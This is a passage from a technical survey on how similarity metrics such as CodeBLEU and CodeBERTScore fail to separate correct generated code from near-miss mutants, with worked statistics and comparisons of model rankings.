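The next table gives the published CodeBLEU scores, followed by single-token cosines worked out for the same programs:

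| Model and reference | CodeBLEU | Cosine, original names | Cosine, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, reference 1 | 0.782 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, reference 2 | 0.433 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-NeMo, reference 1 | 0.530 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-NeMo, reference 2 | 0.824 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Changing the reference reverses the two models' CodeBLEU ranking. The part of the score that compares token sequences changes most, from 0.058 to 0.841 for Mistral-NeMo. Cosine similarity varies much less here, and renaming removes most of the remaining difference. The missing `exposure_time=` still lowers the score, because a tool cannot identify the first argument as the exposure time without the definition of `measure`.

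*Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces REPOCOD, a set of 980 tasks from real software projects, each with tests that the developers wrote. The paper uses a similar example to argue for evaluating code with tests. Two equivalent lines that differ only in the name of a loop variable, `ip` or `image_path`, get a CodeBLEU score of 58 out of 100, while a wrong line that differs from its reference in one number (64 versus 176) gets 77.

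Single-token cosines have the same problem, scoring 0.59 for the equivalent pair and 0.95 for the wrong one. After renaming, the equivalent pair scores 1.00 and the wrong one still scores 0.95, so the ranking is now correct. The examples from VISION and REPOCOD mainly show what happens without normalisation. The two duplicate finders are a harder case because renaming does not help.

### How many correct approaches models produce

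Structural variation would matter less if models and the reference nearly always solved a task in the same way. In *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had each model write ten programs per problem and measured how similar the programs were. Correct programs were generally more alike than the full set of ten. Instruction-tuned models produced programs that were 26% more similar, on average, than those of the same models before tuning.

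Programs for harder problems varied more. In GPT-4's ratings, one version of CodeLlama averaged 94% similarity on the simple HumanEval problems but 57% on competition problems. The choice of similarity measure also matters. On 100 pairs of programs, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with graduate students' judgements, compared with 0.52 for the cosine of learned embeddings.

Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, counted algorithms instead. A language model decided whether two correct programs used the same algorithm, and the researchers grouped the programs accordingly. They then computed the effective number of algorithms:

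EA = exp( −Σ pₘ ln pₘ )

where pₘ is the share of programs in group m. If ten correct programs fall into groups of seven, two and one, EA is 2.2, less than 3 because one group dominates. On easy problems from the contest site AtCoder, EA was 2.08 for human solutions, 1.65 for a small DeepSeek model and 1.22 for GPT-4o. In a set of 25 correct solutions, people used about three different algorithms on average and a model about two.

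The gap persists in newer models. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, had 24 models write 50 programs for each of 1,000 competition problems. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the table of cosines between all the programs, after scaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1. The score is 1 if all programs have the same vector and equals the number of programs if every pair has a cosine of 0. Two programs with a cosine of 0.53 would score 1.7.

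Human solutions had an average diversity score of 14.27, while the most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.84. Repeatedly asking a model for a solution unlike its earlier ones raised diversity considerably. The best model tested this way reached 70.5% of the human score when both had 25 solutions.

Jangra and Muresan's cosines came from an embedding model they had trained to imitate the judgements of larger language models, and it agreed with those judgements only moderately. A score of 14.27 therefore does not mean that people used 14 algorithms. Lee and colleagues' method gives two or three algorithms for human solutions, though to different problems. But in both studies, models' solutions vary less than people's.

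A single reference works well only if it follows the approach that models prefer. Jangra and Muresan compared two human approaches to each problem and found that models tended to use the one that was more popular among people, with a correlation of 0.695. Most correct programs would therefore score low against a reference that takes an unusual approach.

The wording of a request can also change which approach a model prefers. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) added short cues to otherwise identical requests in 46,535 runs. When the task was to visit every node of a tree, none of the classified programs used recursion if the cue stressed memory use, but 89% did if it stressed readability. Over 99% of the programs for this task passed the tests. Even irrelevant details, such as a team's name or a colour theme, changed an algorithm's share of the programs by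 26 percentage points on average.

An average cosine similarity could therefore rise or fall without any change in correctness. Suppose the reference is recursive, and correct programs score 0.95 if they use recursion and 0.60 otherwise. The average would be 0.60 with the memory cue and 0.91 with the readability cue.

### Using several references

One remedy is to collect several correct solutions and give each candidate its highest score against any of them. Mathur and colleagues do this, choosing the best reference separately for each measure. In their example, Qwen2.5-Coder would get 0.782 and Mistral-NeMo 0.824, rather than scores that depend on which reference was available.

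To see the effect on the duplicate finders, suppose the evaluator accepts both the one-line version and the loop with a list as references. Two further correct candidates use sorting and recursion:

```python
# Sorting: equal items end up next to each other
def has_duplicate(xs):
    ys = sorted(xs)
    for i in range(1, len(ys)):
        if ys[i] == ys[i - 1]:
            return True
    return False

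# Recursion: check the first item, then the rest
def has_duplicate(xs):
    if not xs:
        return False
    return xs[0] in xs[1:] or has_duplicate(xs[1:])
```

These are the single-token cosines after renaming:

| Candidate | One-line reference | Loop reference | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a set (correct) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sorting (correct) | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Recursion (correct) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
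| `longest` (different task) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The second reference raises the score of the set-based loop the most, since the two programs differ only in their data structure. But it also raises the score of `longest`, which now scores well above the correct recursive version. Taking the best match can never lower a score, so each added reference can raise the scores of wrong and unrelated programs. An evaluator therefore has to remeasure the baseline for unrelated programs with the full set of references. Scores for a task with ten references are not directly comparable with scores for a task with one.

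The gain from adding a reference depends on how common its approach is. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, a reference from the largest group shares its algorithm with 70% of the correct programs. Adding one from the second group raises this to 90%. A third reference adds only the last 10%, but someone still has to find or write it and confirm that it is correct. Jangra and Muresan kept to two reference solutions per problem partly because each new one would have to differ from all the others. Checking this takes one comparison for two references and 45 for ten.

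Even a reference for every known algorithm would not cover every way of writing the program. Three algorithms, two data structures, an optional helper function, two orders for independent steps and an optional input check give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. A tool could remove some of these differences, for example by sorting independent steps into a standard order, but a candidate may still use an algorithm that none of the references uses. Jangra and Muresan examined the problems whose two reference approaches differed most, and found that ten further human solutions included both approaches for only about 70% of them. They take this as evidence that many problems have more than two valid approaches.

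The easiest way to get more references is to keep generated programs that pass a set of tests. But if a task already has tests, the evaluator can run them on the candidate directly. Extra references are most useful for tasks without tests, where it is also hardest to confirm that a new reference is correct.

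## Why wrong programs can score high

Changing one operator in the reference for `total` can make it wrong for every input except 0. Its vector hardly changes, because 23 of the 24 tokens are the same. The next table shows several small edits to the loop, with single-token cosines to three decimals. The last column gives the number of inputs from 0 to 99 for which the program returns the right sum.

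| Program | Cosine with reference | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: `s -= i` for `s += i` | 0.975 | 1 |
| Bound: `range(n)` for `range(n + 1)` | 0.975 | 1 |
| Bound: `range(n + 2)` for `range(n + 1)` | 0.975 | 0 |
| Constant: `s = 1` for `s = 0` | 0.976 | 0 |
| Variable: `return i` for `return s` | 0.975 | 2 |
| Harmless edit: `range(1, n + 1)` | 0.977 | 100 |
| The formula, `n * (n + 1) // 2` | 0.651 | 100 |

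The harmless edit only skips the step that adds 0, yet it scores almost the same as the five harmful ones. The cosine depends on how many tokens changed and how often they occur, and both are similar for all six edits. The formula shares far fewer tokens with the reference, even though it gives the right answer every time.

*LoCaL* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) gives the example of a function that checks whether a text is a palindrome. The reference compares each character with the one in the mirror position and returns `False` if they differ. A faulty copy replaces `!=` with `==`. A correct alternative reverses the text and compares the result with the original.

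Dristi and Dwyer measure surface similarity by averaging two scores, one for how few characters would need editing and one for how similar the syntax trees are. The faulty copy scores 0.99 and the correct alternative 0.48. Single-token cosines rank them in the same order, at 0.99 and 0.57. Renaming raises the correct alternative to 0.80, still well below the faulty copy.

### How length hides an error

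The longer the program, the less a single wrong token affects the cosine. Let S be the sum of squares of the reference's counts. Suppose an edit replaces one occurrence of a token that occurs x times in the reference with a token that occurs y times there. Then

cosine = (S − x + y) / √(S × (S − 2x + 2y + 2)) ≈ 1 − 1/S

The approximation holds when x and y are small compared with √S. For `s -= i`, S is 40, x is 1 and y is 0, so the cosine is 39/40 = 0.975.

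Multiplying every token count in a program by five multiplies S by 25. The next table shows the formula's results for longer programs with the same mix of tokens, each with one `+=` changed to `-=`. The last column is for a correct rewrite whose token proportions also stay the same.

| Tokens in reference | S | Cosine with one wrong operator | Cosine of a correct rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 | 0.975 | 0.65 |
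| 120 | 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.65 |
| 480 | 16,000 | 0.99994 | 0.65 |

Real programs introduce new names as they get longer, so S grows more slowly than in the table. But S is never less than the number of tokens, so one wrong token in a 500-token program lowers the cosine by about 0.002 at most. However long the program is, one wrong operator can still make all of its output wrong if the rest of the program uses the sum.

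Comparing token pairs or triples increases the penalty, since one wrong token alters two or three of them, but the penalty still shrinks as the program gets longer. CodeBERTScore's penalty also shrinks with length, because it averages the best match of each token. If a wrong operator in a 200-token program has a best match of 0.90 and the other 199 tokens match perfectly, precision and recall are both 0.9995. A cut-off that rejected this program would also reject almost every correct program written independently of the reference.

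### The pairs in LoCaL

To measure how much this matters, Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs. Each pair contains a reference program and either a faster version or a mutant of it. An October 2025 revision of the paper was titled *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, but the published version has the original title and the same number of pairs.

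The references come from four existing collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain single functions, while APPS and PIE contain whole programs. PIE already pairs slow programs with faster ones that do the same thing. Dristi and Dwyer used all 164 problems in HumanEval and the 100 longest programs from each of the other three, because longer programs have more places to make a change.

For the other three collections, GPT-4 wrote the faster versions. It could, for example, change the algorithm or data structure or store results for reuse, and it could skip a program if it found no improvement. A programmer might make the same kinds of changes for practical reasons.

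The mutants come from MutPy, a mutation testing tool. Such a tool makes many slightly faulty copies of a program, which programmers normally use to check whether their tests catch the faults. Dristi and Dwyer changed MutPy to save every copy. MutPy's edits include deleting an arithmetic operator and making a loop run zero times.

| Kind of pair | Functions | Whole programs | Total | Average surface similarity | Average agreement in behaviour |
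|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised version | 200 | 265 | 465 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Mutant | 1,148 | 1,504 | 2,652 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Mutants outnumber GPT-4's optimized versions because MutPy can make many mutants from one reference, whereas GPT-4 often found only one way to speed a program up. GPT-4's versions also failed to compile more often.

### Labelling by differential fuzzing

The last column of the table comes from *differential fuzzing*, which means running two programs on many generated inputs and counting how often their outputs agree. It doesn't require anyone to work out the correct answers, because the reference supplies them. Dristi and Dwyer's procedure has four steps:

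1. GPT-4 reads the task and an example input, then writes code that restricts the generator to allowed inputs. If a function takes a sorted list and its length, for instance, the generator has to sort the list and compute the length instead of picking a random number. The researchers checked all these restrictions by hand.
2. Atheris, a tool that generates inputs by altering bytes, produces 2,000 inputs for a pair of functions or 1,000 for a pair of whole programs, which take longer to run.
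3. Both programs run on each input, and the tool computes the share of inputs on which the outputs are identical.
4. The tool repeats the process five times with new inputs and averages the shares. Dristi and Dwyer leave out pairs that run out of time.

MBPP has only three tests per problem on average, so fuzzing, which uses many more inputs, is more likely to expose a difference. Fuzzing also gives a graded result, so a mutant that fails only on negative numbers gets a higher label than one that always fails.

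However, the label depends on how often the generator produces inputs that expose the fault. Dristi and Dwyer give the faulty palindrome check an agreement of 0.00, but it returns the right answer for `abc`. The middle letter equals itself, so the faulty condition holds and the function returns `False`. The function is wrong for every non-empty palindrome and for some other texts, such as `ab`.

A candidate that agrees with the reference on 99% of the allowed inputs is still functionally incorrect.

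### How four measures scored the pairs

Dristi and Dwyer tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore. Only CodeBERTScore uses cosine similarity between embeddings. CodeScore is a language model trained in *CodeScore* (2023) to predict what share of tests a candidate program will pass and whether it will run. It is a different tool from CodeScore-R.

The researchers first took 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs from PIE, where both programs in a pair do the same thing. A measure of behaviour should give all of these pairs the same high score, however different the programs look. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the pairs' surface similarity. This correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. CodeBERTScore had the highest correlation of the four measures, at 0.88.

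They then computed each measure's mean error, the average absolute difference between its score and the agreement found by fuzzing. The table shows this error for the two kinds of pair in LoCaL and for 854 pairs from CodeScore's test data, which they relabelled by fuzzing.

| Measure | Correlation with surface similarity | Mean error: CodeScore's test data | Mean error: optimised versions | Mean error: mutants |
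|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

CodeBERTScore has an error of only 0.16 on the optimised versions because it gives nearly every pair a high score, and nearly every pair there deserves one. Dristi and Dwyer report that its average score on LoCaL is 0.91. Giving every pair a score of 0.91 would produce an error of between 0.07 and 0.11 on the optimised versions and about 0.83 on the mutants, and CodeBERTScore's error is higher on both.

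The two errors imply that CodeBERTScore gives the faulty mutants higher scores, on average, than the working optimised versions. The optimised versions agree with their references 98.5% of the time, so an error of 0.16 implies an average score of roughly 0.83. The mutants agree only 9.3% of the time, so an error of 0.90 implies an average of about 0.99.

This ordering is better evidence than the error over the whole set, which is 0.79 for CodeBERTScore. Because 85% of the pairs are mutants, a tool that scored every pair 0 would have an error of 0.23, lower than the error of any of the four measures.

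CrystalBLEU has the lowest error on mutants and the highest on optimised versions. In this test it ignored the 50 most common token sequences, which sometimes left so little in common with the reference code that the score was zero. A zero is accurate for mutants, which are wrong, but not for optimised versions, which are correct.

Dristi and Dwyer also examined the 100 pairs on which each measure did worst. All four measures did worst on pairs from APPS, followed by PIE, the two collections of whole programs. This would be expected if errors are harder to detect in longer code, although whole programs also differ from functions in other ways, such as reading their own input.

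### Distinguishability

The paper that introduced CrystalBLEU judged similarity measures by their *distinguishability*:

d = average score of equivalent pairs / average score of non-equivalent pairs

A value above 1 means equivalent programs score higher on average. CrystalBLEU did well on this test, but the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems. Such programs share little apart from common syntax, which CrystalBLEU removes.

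Dristi and Dwyer repeated the test with 100 equivalent pairs from PIE, comparing these first with 100 pairs of unrelated programs and then with 100 mutants paired with their originals. They chose only mutants that disagreed with the original on every generated input. They ran the experiment ten times with new samples, and the table gives the averages.

| Measure | Equivalent pairs | Unrelated programs | Mutants | d with unrelated programs | d with mutants |
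|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

CrystalBLEU falls from first place to last. Its original result was genuine, but it showed only that the measure can distinguish programs written for different tasks. A user checking whether a candidate is correct usually already knows that it attempts the right task.

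CodeBERTScore's value falls only from 1.25 to 0.90 because its scores all lie close together, which keeps the ratio between any two averages close to 1. The small drop doesn't make it more robust, since it ranks the groups in the same order as the other three measures in both cases.

The size of d means little, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their own measure, CodeBERTScore. Raising every score to the same power doesn't change how pairs rank, but it let them push distinguishability as high as 120,000. If every pair had its group's average score given above, raising the scores to the tenth power would change d from 1.25 to about 9.6 for unrelated programs, and from 0.90 to about 0.34 for mutants. The ratio would move further from 1 but stay on the same side of it. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing measures by how they rank examples.

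### Retraining CodeScore

CodeScore had an error of 0.08 on its own test data but 0.75 on LoCaL, possibly because its training data contained too few misleading pairs. Its test data also lacked such pairs. None of the 854 combined a surface similarity of at least 0.90 with an agreement of at most 0.10, whereas 60% of LoCaL's mutants do.

Dristi and Dwyer therefore retrained CodeScore on 2,026 pairs, replacing a growing share of the original training pairs with pairs from LoCaL. They kept all pairs based on PIE out of training and used 259 of them as a test, along with 259 of CodeScore's original test pairs. For each mixture they trained five models and averaged the errors:

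| Share of training pairs from LoCaL | Mean error on original test pairs | Mean error on LoCaL test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Replacing a tenth of the training pairs with LoCaL pairs halved the error on LoCaL, and training only on LoCaL pairs cut it by about 85%. The researchers conclude that such data could help measures depend less on how code looks, but they call the experiment exploratory.

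A less encouraging explanation is that a model can do well on LoCaL without learning what operators do. In LoCaL, the pairs that look most alike usually behave differently, and the pairs that look less alike usually behave the same, so a model can do well by learning that rule alone. Such a model would wrongly reject the harmless edit `range(1, n + 1)`. Testing this explanation would require many small edits that keep the behaviour, and LoCaL has few of them.

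The error on the original test pairs hardly changed, so what the model learned from LoCaL helped little there. All the retrained models also did much worse on those pairs than the original CodeScore, which had far more training data.

### Do the results apply to ordinary generated code?

Dristi and Dwyer chose their pairs to be difficult, so an error of 0.90 on mutants does not estimate CodeBERTScore's error on a typical set of candidates. They also chose the limits of the "misleading" regions, such as the 0.90 and 0.10 above, to maximize the difference between the four measures' errors inside those regions and their errors elsewhere. LoCaL shows that the measures can fail badly and in which direction, but how often they fail this way in practice depends on how many candidates are near misses.

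LoCaL also contains only Python. This matters little for count vectors, since the formula for one wrong token is the same in any language. For embeddings, security repairs provide some evidence that flawed code scores high in other languages too. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with their repaired versions from PrimeVul, a C and C++ dataset. The average CodeBERT cosine between the two versions is 0.9988, with a standard deviation of 0.0036. These flaws come from real software, so the high scores are not limited to artificial mutants.

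Most repairs change only a few tokens, so the cosine will be high whether or not they work. According to the paper, though, a high cosine may mean that the repair is incomplete. CodeBERT also gives unrelated programs a high cosine.

Newer embedding models also often score mutants above correct programs. Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, collected 939 Python tasks, each with a correct program and up to four mutants that fail at least one test. They ranked the programs by the cosine similarity between each program's embedding and that of the task description. With Gemini Embedding 2, the best of the 23 embedding set-ups they tried, at least one mutant scored above the correct program in 67% of the tasks. The figure was 78% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and ordering five programs at random would give 80%.

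Gemini's model still placed a working program among the first ten results for every task, out of 4,694 programs. It was excellent at finding the right topic but only slightly better than chance at picking the correct version. Kapoor and Khan compare code with a description, not with reference code, so their percentages don't apply to reference-based scoring. There, the mutant may have an even greater advantage, since it is nearly identical to the reference, which gets a perfect score.

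Their work also shows why mutants need testing before they can serve as examples of wrong code. When they asked two earlier Claude models to write faulty programs, 127 of the 400 programs were correct. They then switched to GPT-5.4 and allowed only six kinds of small edit, such as a wrong comparison or swapped arguments. Only 3 of the first 4,112 mutants passed their tests.

It is less clear whether mutants resemble the mistakes that language models make. Kapoor and Khan cite research that found mutants to be useful substitutes for real faults when programmers assess their tests. But a language model may also misread the task or choose an unsuitable algorithm. The resulting program can look quite different from the reference, in which case a low similarity score would be correct.

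Some wrong candidates differ from a correct program by about one expression. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Java task that asks how often one string occurs inside another, counting overlaps. After each match, the correct candidate moves ahead by one character, while the wrong one moves ahead by the length of the search string. The wrong one therefore counts `aa` twice in `aaaa` instead of three times, but its count is right whenever the matches don't overlap. CodeBERTScore still ranked the correct candidate higher.

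This error also shows up rarely, whereas most LoCaL mutants disagree with the reference on nearly every input, so even a few tests would catch them. A measure trained on mutants may not detect subtler mistakes, or larger ones. CodeScore-R was trained to give mutants low scores, yet it still accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong programs.

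## How similarity scores compare with test results on model output

Scoring tools are ordinarily used on programs that a language model wrote to solve a task, unlike the mutants in LoCaL. Researchers can check the scores by running the same programs on tests. The correlation between similarity and passing the tests ranges from slightly below 0 to above 0.9, depending on what one compares.

### Four ways to measure agreement

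Suppose a model writes eight candidates, and four of them pass the tests. These are their similarity scores:

| Test result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Fail | 0.97, 0.75, 0.70, 0.50 |

The *point-biserial correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the score and a label that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of the passing and failing programs, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of programs that pass. Here the averages are 0.80 and 0.73, s is 0.153 and p is 0.5, so r is 0.23. r also depends on p. If 95% of the programs passed, the same averages and standard deviation would give an r of only 0.10.

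The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) avoids this drawback. The curve plots the share of passing programs that score above a cut-off against the share of failing programs that do, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing program scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and the passing program scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUC is 0.625. Random scores would give about 0.5.

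An evaluator who must accept or reject each program needs the error rates at a threshold. With a cut-off of 0.78, the tool accepts one of the four wrong programs and rejects one of the four correct ones. With a cut-off of 0.90, it still accepts that wrong program, which scores 0.97, and rejects two more correct ones. Error rates can reveal problems that an average error doesn't show. CodeScore-R had the lowest average error of the measures in its study, yet it accepted 78% of the wrong programs.

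*Rank correlation* uses only the order of the scores. Kendall's τ counts the pairs that two measures put in the same order (concordant) or in opposite orders (discordant):

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

With pass/fail labels, a pair counts only if one program passes and the other fails. The example gives τ = (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25, which is 2 × AUC − 1. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between an item's two ranks. For m items without ties,

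ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Researchers can also rank whole models by average similarity and by pass@1, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. Unlike the other statistics, this correlation measures how well similarity orders models, and a measure may order models correctly without showing which of their programs work.

### The effect of pooling problems

Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one. The easy problem has one obvious solution, so all ten programs score 0.90, and nine pass. The hard problem allows many approaches, so all ten programs score 0.50, and one passes. Because the scores within each problem are identical, they can't distinguish working programs from failing ones. But across all 20 programs, the passing ones average 0.86 and the failing ones 0.54. The point-biserial correlation is 0.80 and the AUC is 0.90, only because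 the easy problem has both higher scores and more passing programs.

Pooling scores across problems can also hide a real relationship between similarity and correctness. Suppose the passing program scores 0.90 and the failing one 0.85 on one problem, and that they score 0.60 and 0.55 on another. The passing program scores higher on each problem, but the pooled correlation is only 0.16, because scores differ much more between problems than between right and wrong answers. For the same reason, any cut-off low enough to accept the correct program that scores 0.60 also accepts the wrong one that scores 0.85.

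Comparing only programs for the same problem avoids both effects. It shows how useful a score is for choosing among several answers to one task, but not whether a fixed cut-off would work across tasks.

### Why averages can rank models

Cosine similarity can rank models correctly even when it only weakly separates passing programs from failing ones. Suppose passing programs average 0.80 and failing ones 0.76, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.13. A passing program then outscores a failing one in only about 59% of pairs. A model that passes 60% of its tasks should average 0.784, and one that passes 40% should average 0.776. The better model has the higher average about 71% of the time with 164 tasks and about 97% of the time with 1,800, because more of the random variation cancels out.

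A consistent difference in style does not cancel out across tasks. If one model's style raises its average similarity by 0.05 without making its programs more correct, that increase is about six times the difference of 0.008 in the example. Adding tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Similarity is therefore most useful for ranking models whose pass rates differ greatly.

### CodeBERTScore's reported correlations

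Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs often overlapped even among answers to the same HumanEval problem. Zhou and colleagues tested CodeBERTScore on programs that a later version of Codex wrote for HumanEval problems in four languages. They computed τ only between programs for the same problem. The table shows τ for CodeBERTScore, BLEU and METEOR, an older translation measure that also compares words but gives more weight to recall. The last column converts τ to the share of pairs in which CodeBERTScore ranks the passing program higher, excluding ties.

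| Language | BLEU, τ | METEOR, τ | CodeBERTScore, τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.481 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 78% |
| C++ | 0.112 | 0.301 | 0.327 | 66% |
| Python | 0.393 | 0.418 | 0.422 | 71% |
| JavaScript | 0.248 | 0.324 | 0.319 | 66% |

CodeBERTScore is clearly better than chance, but it puts between a fifth and a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Its advantage over BLEU is large in C++ and very small in Python, where BLEU gets 70% of the pairs right. METEOR, which uses no code model, does about as well as CodeBERTScore in every language, so much of the improvement over BLEU in this test did not require embeddings.

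The figures also leave out any problem on which Codex's answers all passed or all failed, since such a problem provides no pair of passing and failing answers to compare.

CodeBERTScore agreed somewhat better with people's opinions. Experienced developers graded short Python snippets from 0 to 4, and the rank correlation with their grades (Kendall's τ) was 0.517 for CodeBERTScore and 0.374 for BLEU. They graded how helpful a snippet was, so a nearly correct answer could earn a good grade.

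### Naik's study of ten models

Naik examined CodeBERTScore a year later with programs from ten language models. Each model wrote one program for each of 164 HumanEval problems and 257 MBPP problems, for a total of 4,210 programs. CodeBERTScore had a point-biserial correlation of 0.162 with passing the tests across all the programs. BERTScore, the measure for ordinary text that CodeBERTScore is based on, had a correlation of 0.103.

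Both correlations are statistically significant, but with so many programs even a weak one would be significant. A correlation of 0.162 means the test result accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the scores. On average, passing programs scored only about 0.04 higher than failing ones, while the standard deviation of the scores was 0.131.

Edit similarity, a much simpler measure, did slightly better, with a correlation with passing of 0.186. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the candidate into the reference, divides the count by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. Naik uses it to estimate editing effort, and CodeBERTScore correlated strongly with it (τ = 0.72, ρ = 0.89). CodeBERTScore was therefore a far better indicator of how much the text differed from the reference than of whether the program worked.

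The averages for whole models look quite different. This table gives each model's average CodeBERTScore (F1) and the share of its programs that passed:

| Model | HumanEval: score | HumanEval: passed | MBPP: score | MBPP: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.857 | 66.5% | 0.862 | 80.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 0.830 | 65.2% | 0.857 | 61.9% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 0.832 | 59.8% | 0.802 | 36.6% |
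| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.838 | 56.7% | 0.844 | 78.6% |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 0.809 | 54.3% | 0.825 | 52.9% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 0.799 | 50.0% | 0.749 | 49.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.800 | 48.8% | 0.809 | 45.1% |
| StarChat2-15B | 0.500 | 36.6% | 0.807 | 53.3% |
| WizardCoder-13B | 0.737 | 2.4% | 0.752 | 1.2% |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 0.705 | 1.8% | 0.755 | 2.7% |

The rank correlation between the models' similarity scores and their test results, which the study does not report, is 0.90 for HumanEval and 0.82 for MBPP. It stays above 0.8 on both sets without WizardCoder and CodeLLaMA, the two models that solved almost nothing. The similarity scores therefore put the models in roughly the right order, even though they hardly distinguish working programs from broken ones.

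Similarity scores still misrank some models badly. On HumanEval, StarChat2 has by far the lowest average similarity score, although it solved over a third of the problems and CodeLLaMA solved only three. On MBPP, CodeGemma has the lowest average similarity score but ranks sixth by test results.

Differences between the averages in the table account for about 95% of the correlation of 0.162. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, a measure of how they vary together, divided by both standard deviations. The covariance of scores and test results over all 4,210 programs is about 0.0106, and the averages alone produce about 0.0100 of it. Within one model's answers to one set of problems, the correlation is about 0.01. Ranking all of a single model's answers by CodeBERTScore would have shown almost nothing about which ones passed.

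### Why the two studies differ

The Python correlations, 0.422 from Zhou and colleagues and 0.162 from Naik, are different statistics, so part of the gap could come from their different scales. If the scores in Naik's study were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.162 would correspond to about 59% of pairs in the right order. This estimate is rough because the real distribution is lopsided, but it is well below the 71% that Zhou and colleagues found.

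The more important difference is probably which programs the researchers compared. Zhou and colleagues compared answers to the same problem from the same model, whereas Naik pooled all problems and all models. Scores vary between problems because references differ in length and some programs can be written in more ways than others. In the earlier example with two problems, this variation alone reduced a perfect relationship to a correlation of 0.16. The near-zero correlation within each model's answers fits this explanation, since those answers are all to different problems. Problem difficulty evidently didn't inflate the correlation much in this case.

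The two studies also used different settings. Zhou and colleagues used F3 and chose which model layer to use based on its results on part of the HumanEval data, whereas Naik used F1 and included a second set of problems. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The two results suit different uses. If a model has written several answers to one problem and there are no tests, choosing the answer with the highest CodeBERTScore should somewhat improve the odds of picking a correct one. But this requires a reference, and someone who already has a correct solution rarely needs to choose among generated ones. Naik's figure is more relevant for deciding whether a particular program is correct.

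### DevBench: nine recent models

Both studies used short, self-contained problems and models that are now old. The DevBench tasks are closer to what a programming assistant does. A model receives the code before and after a gap and must fill it. Kumarappan and colleagues based the tasks on patterns in more than a billion real completions.

It isn't entirely clear which vectors the benchmark's cosine similarity compares. Kumarappan and colleagues describe the measure as "token-based" but cite CodeBERTScore, which uses embeddings. When code can't be split into tokens, they use short sequences of characters instead. This suggests count vectors, because CodeBERT's tokeniser can split any text and would not need a fallback. The low scores also suggest count vectors. One model averaged 0.40 in Java, although CodeBERTScore gives even unrelated Java programs about 0.78. Missing completions could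 also lower the averages, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Kumarappan and colleagues report the average cosine for each language. The next table averages these figures over the six languages and compares the resulting ranking with the one by pass@1:

| Model | Pass@1 | Average cosine | Rank by pass@1 | Rank by cosine | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 0.580 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 0.693 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
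| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 0.533 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 0.685 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | 0.443 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 0.587 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28.2% | 0.430 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% | 0.368 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.0% | 0.370 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

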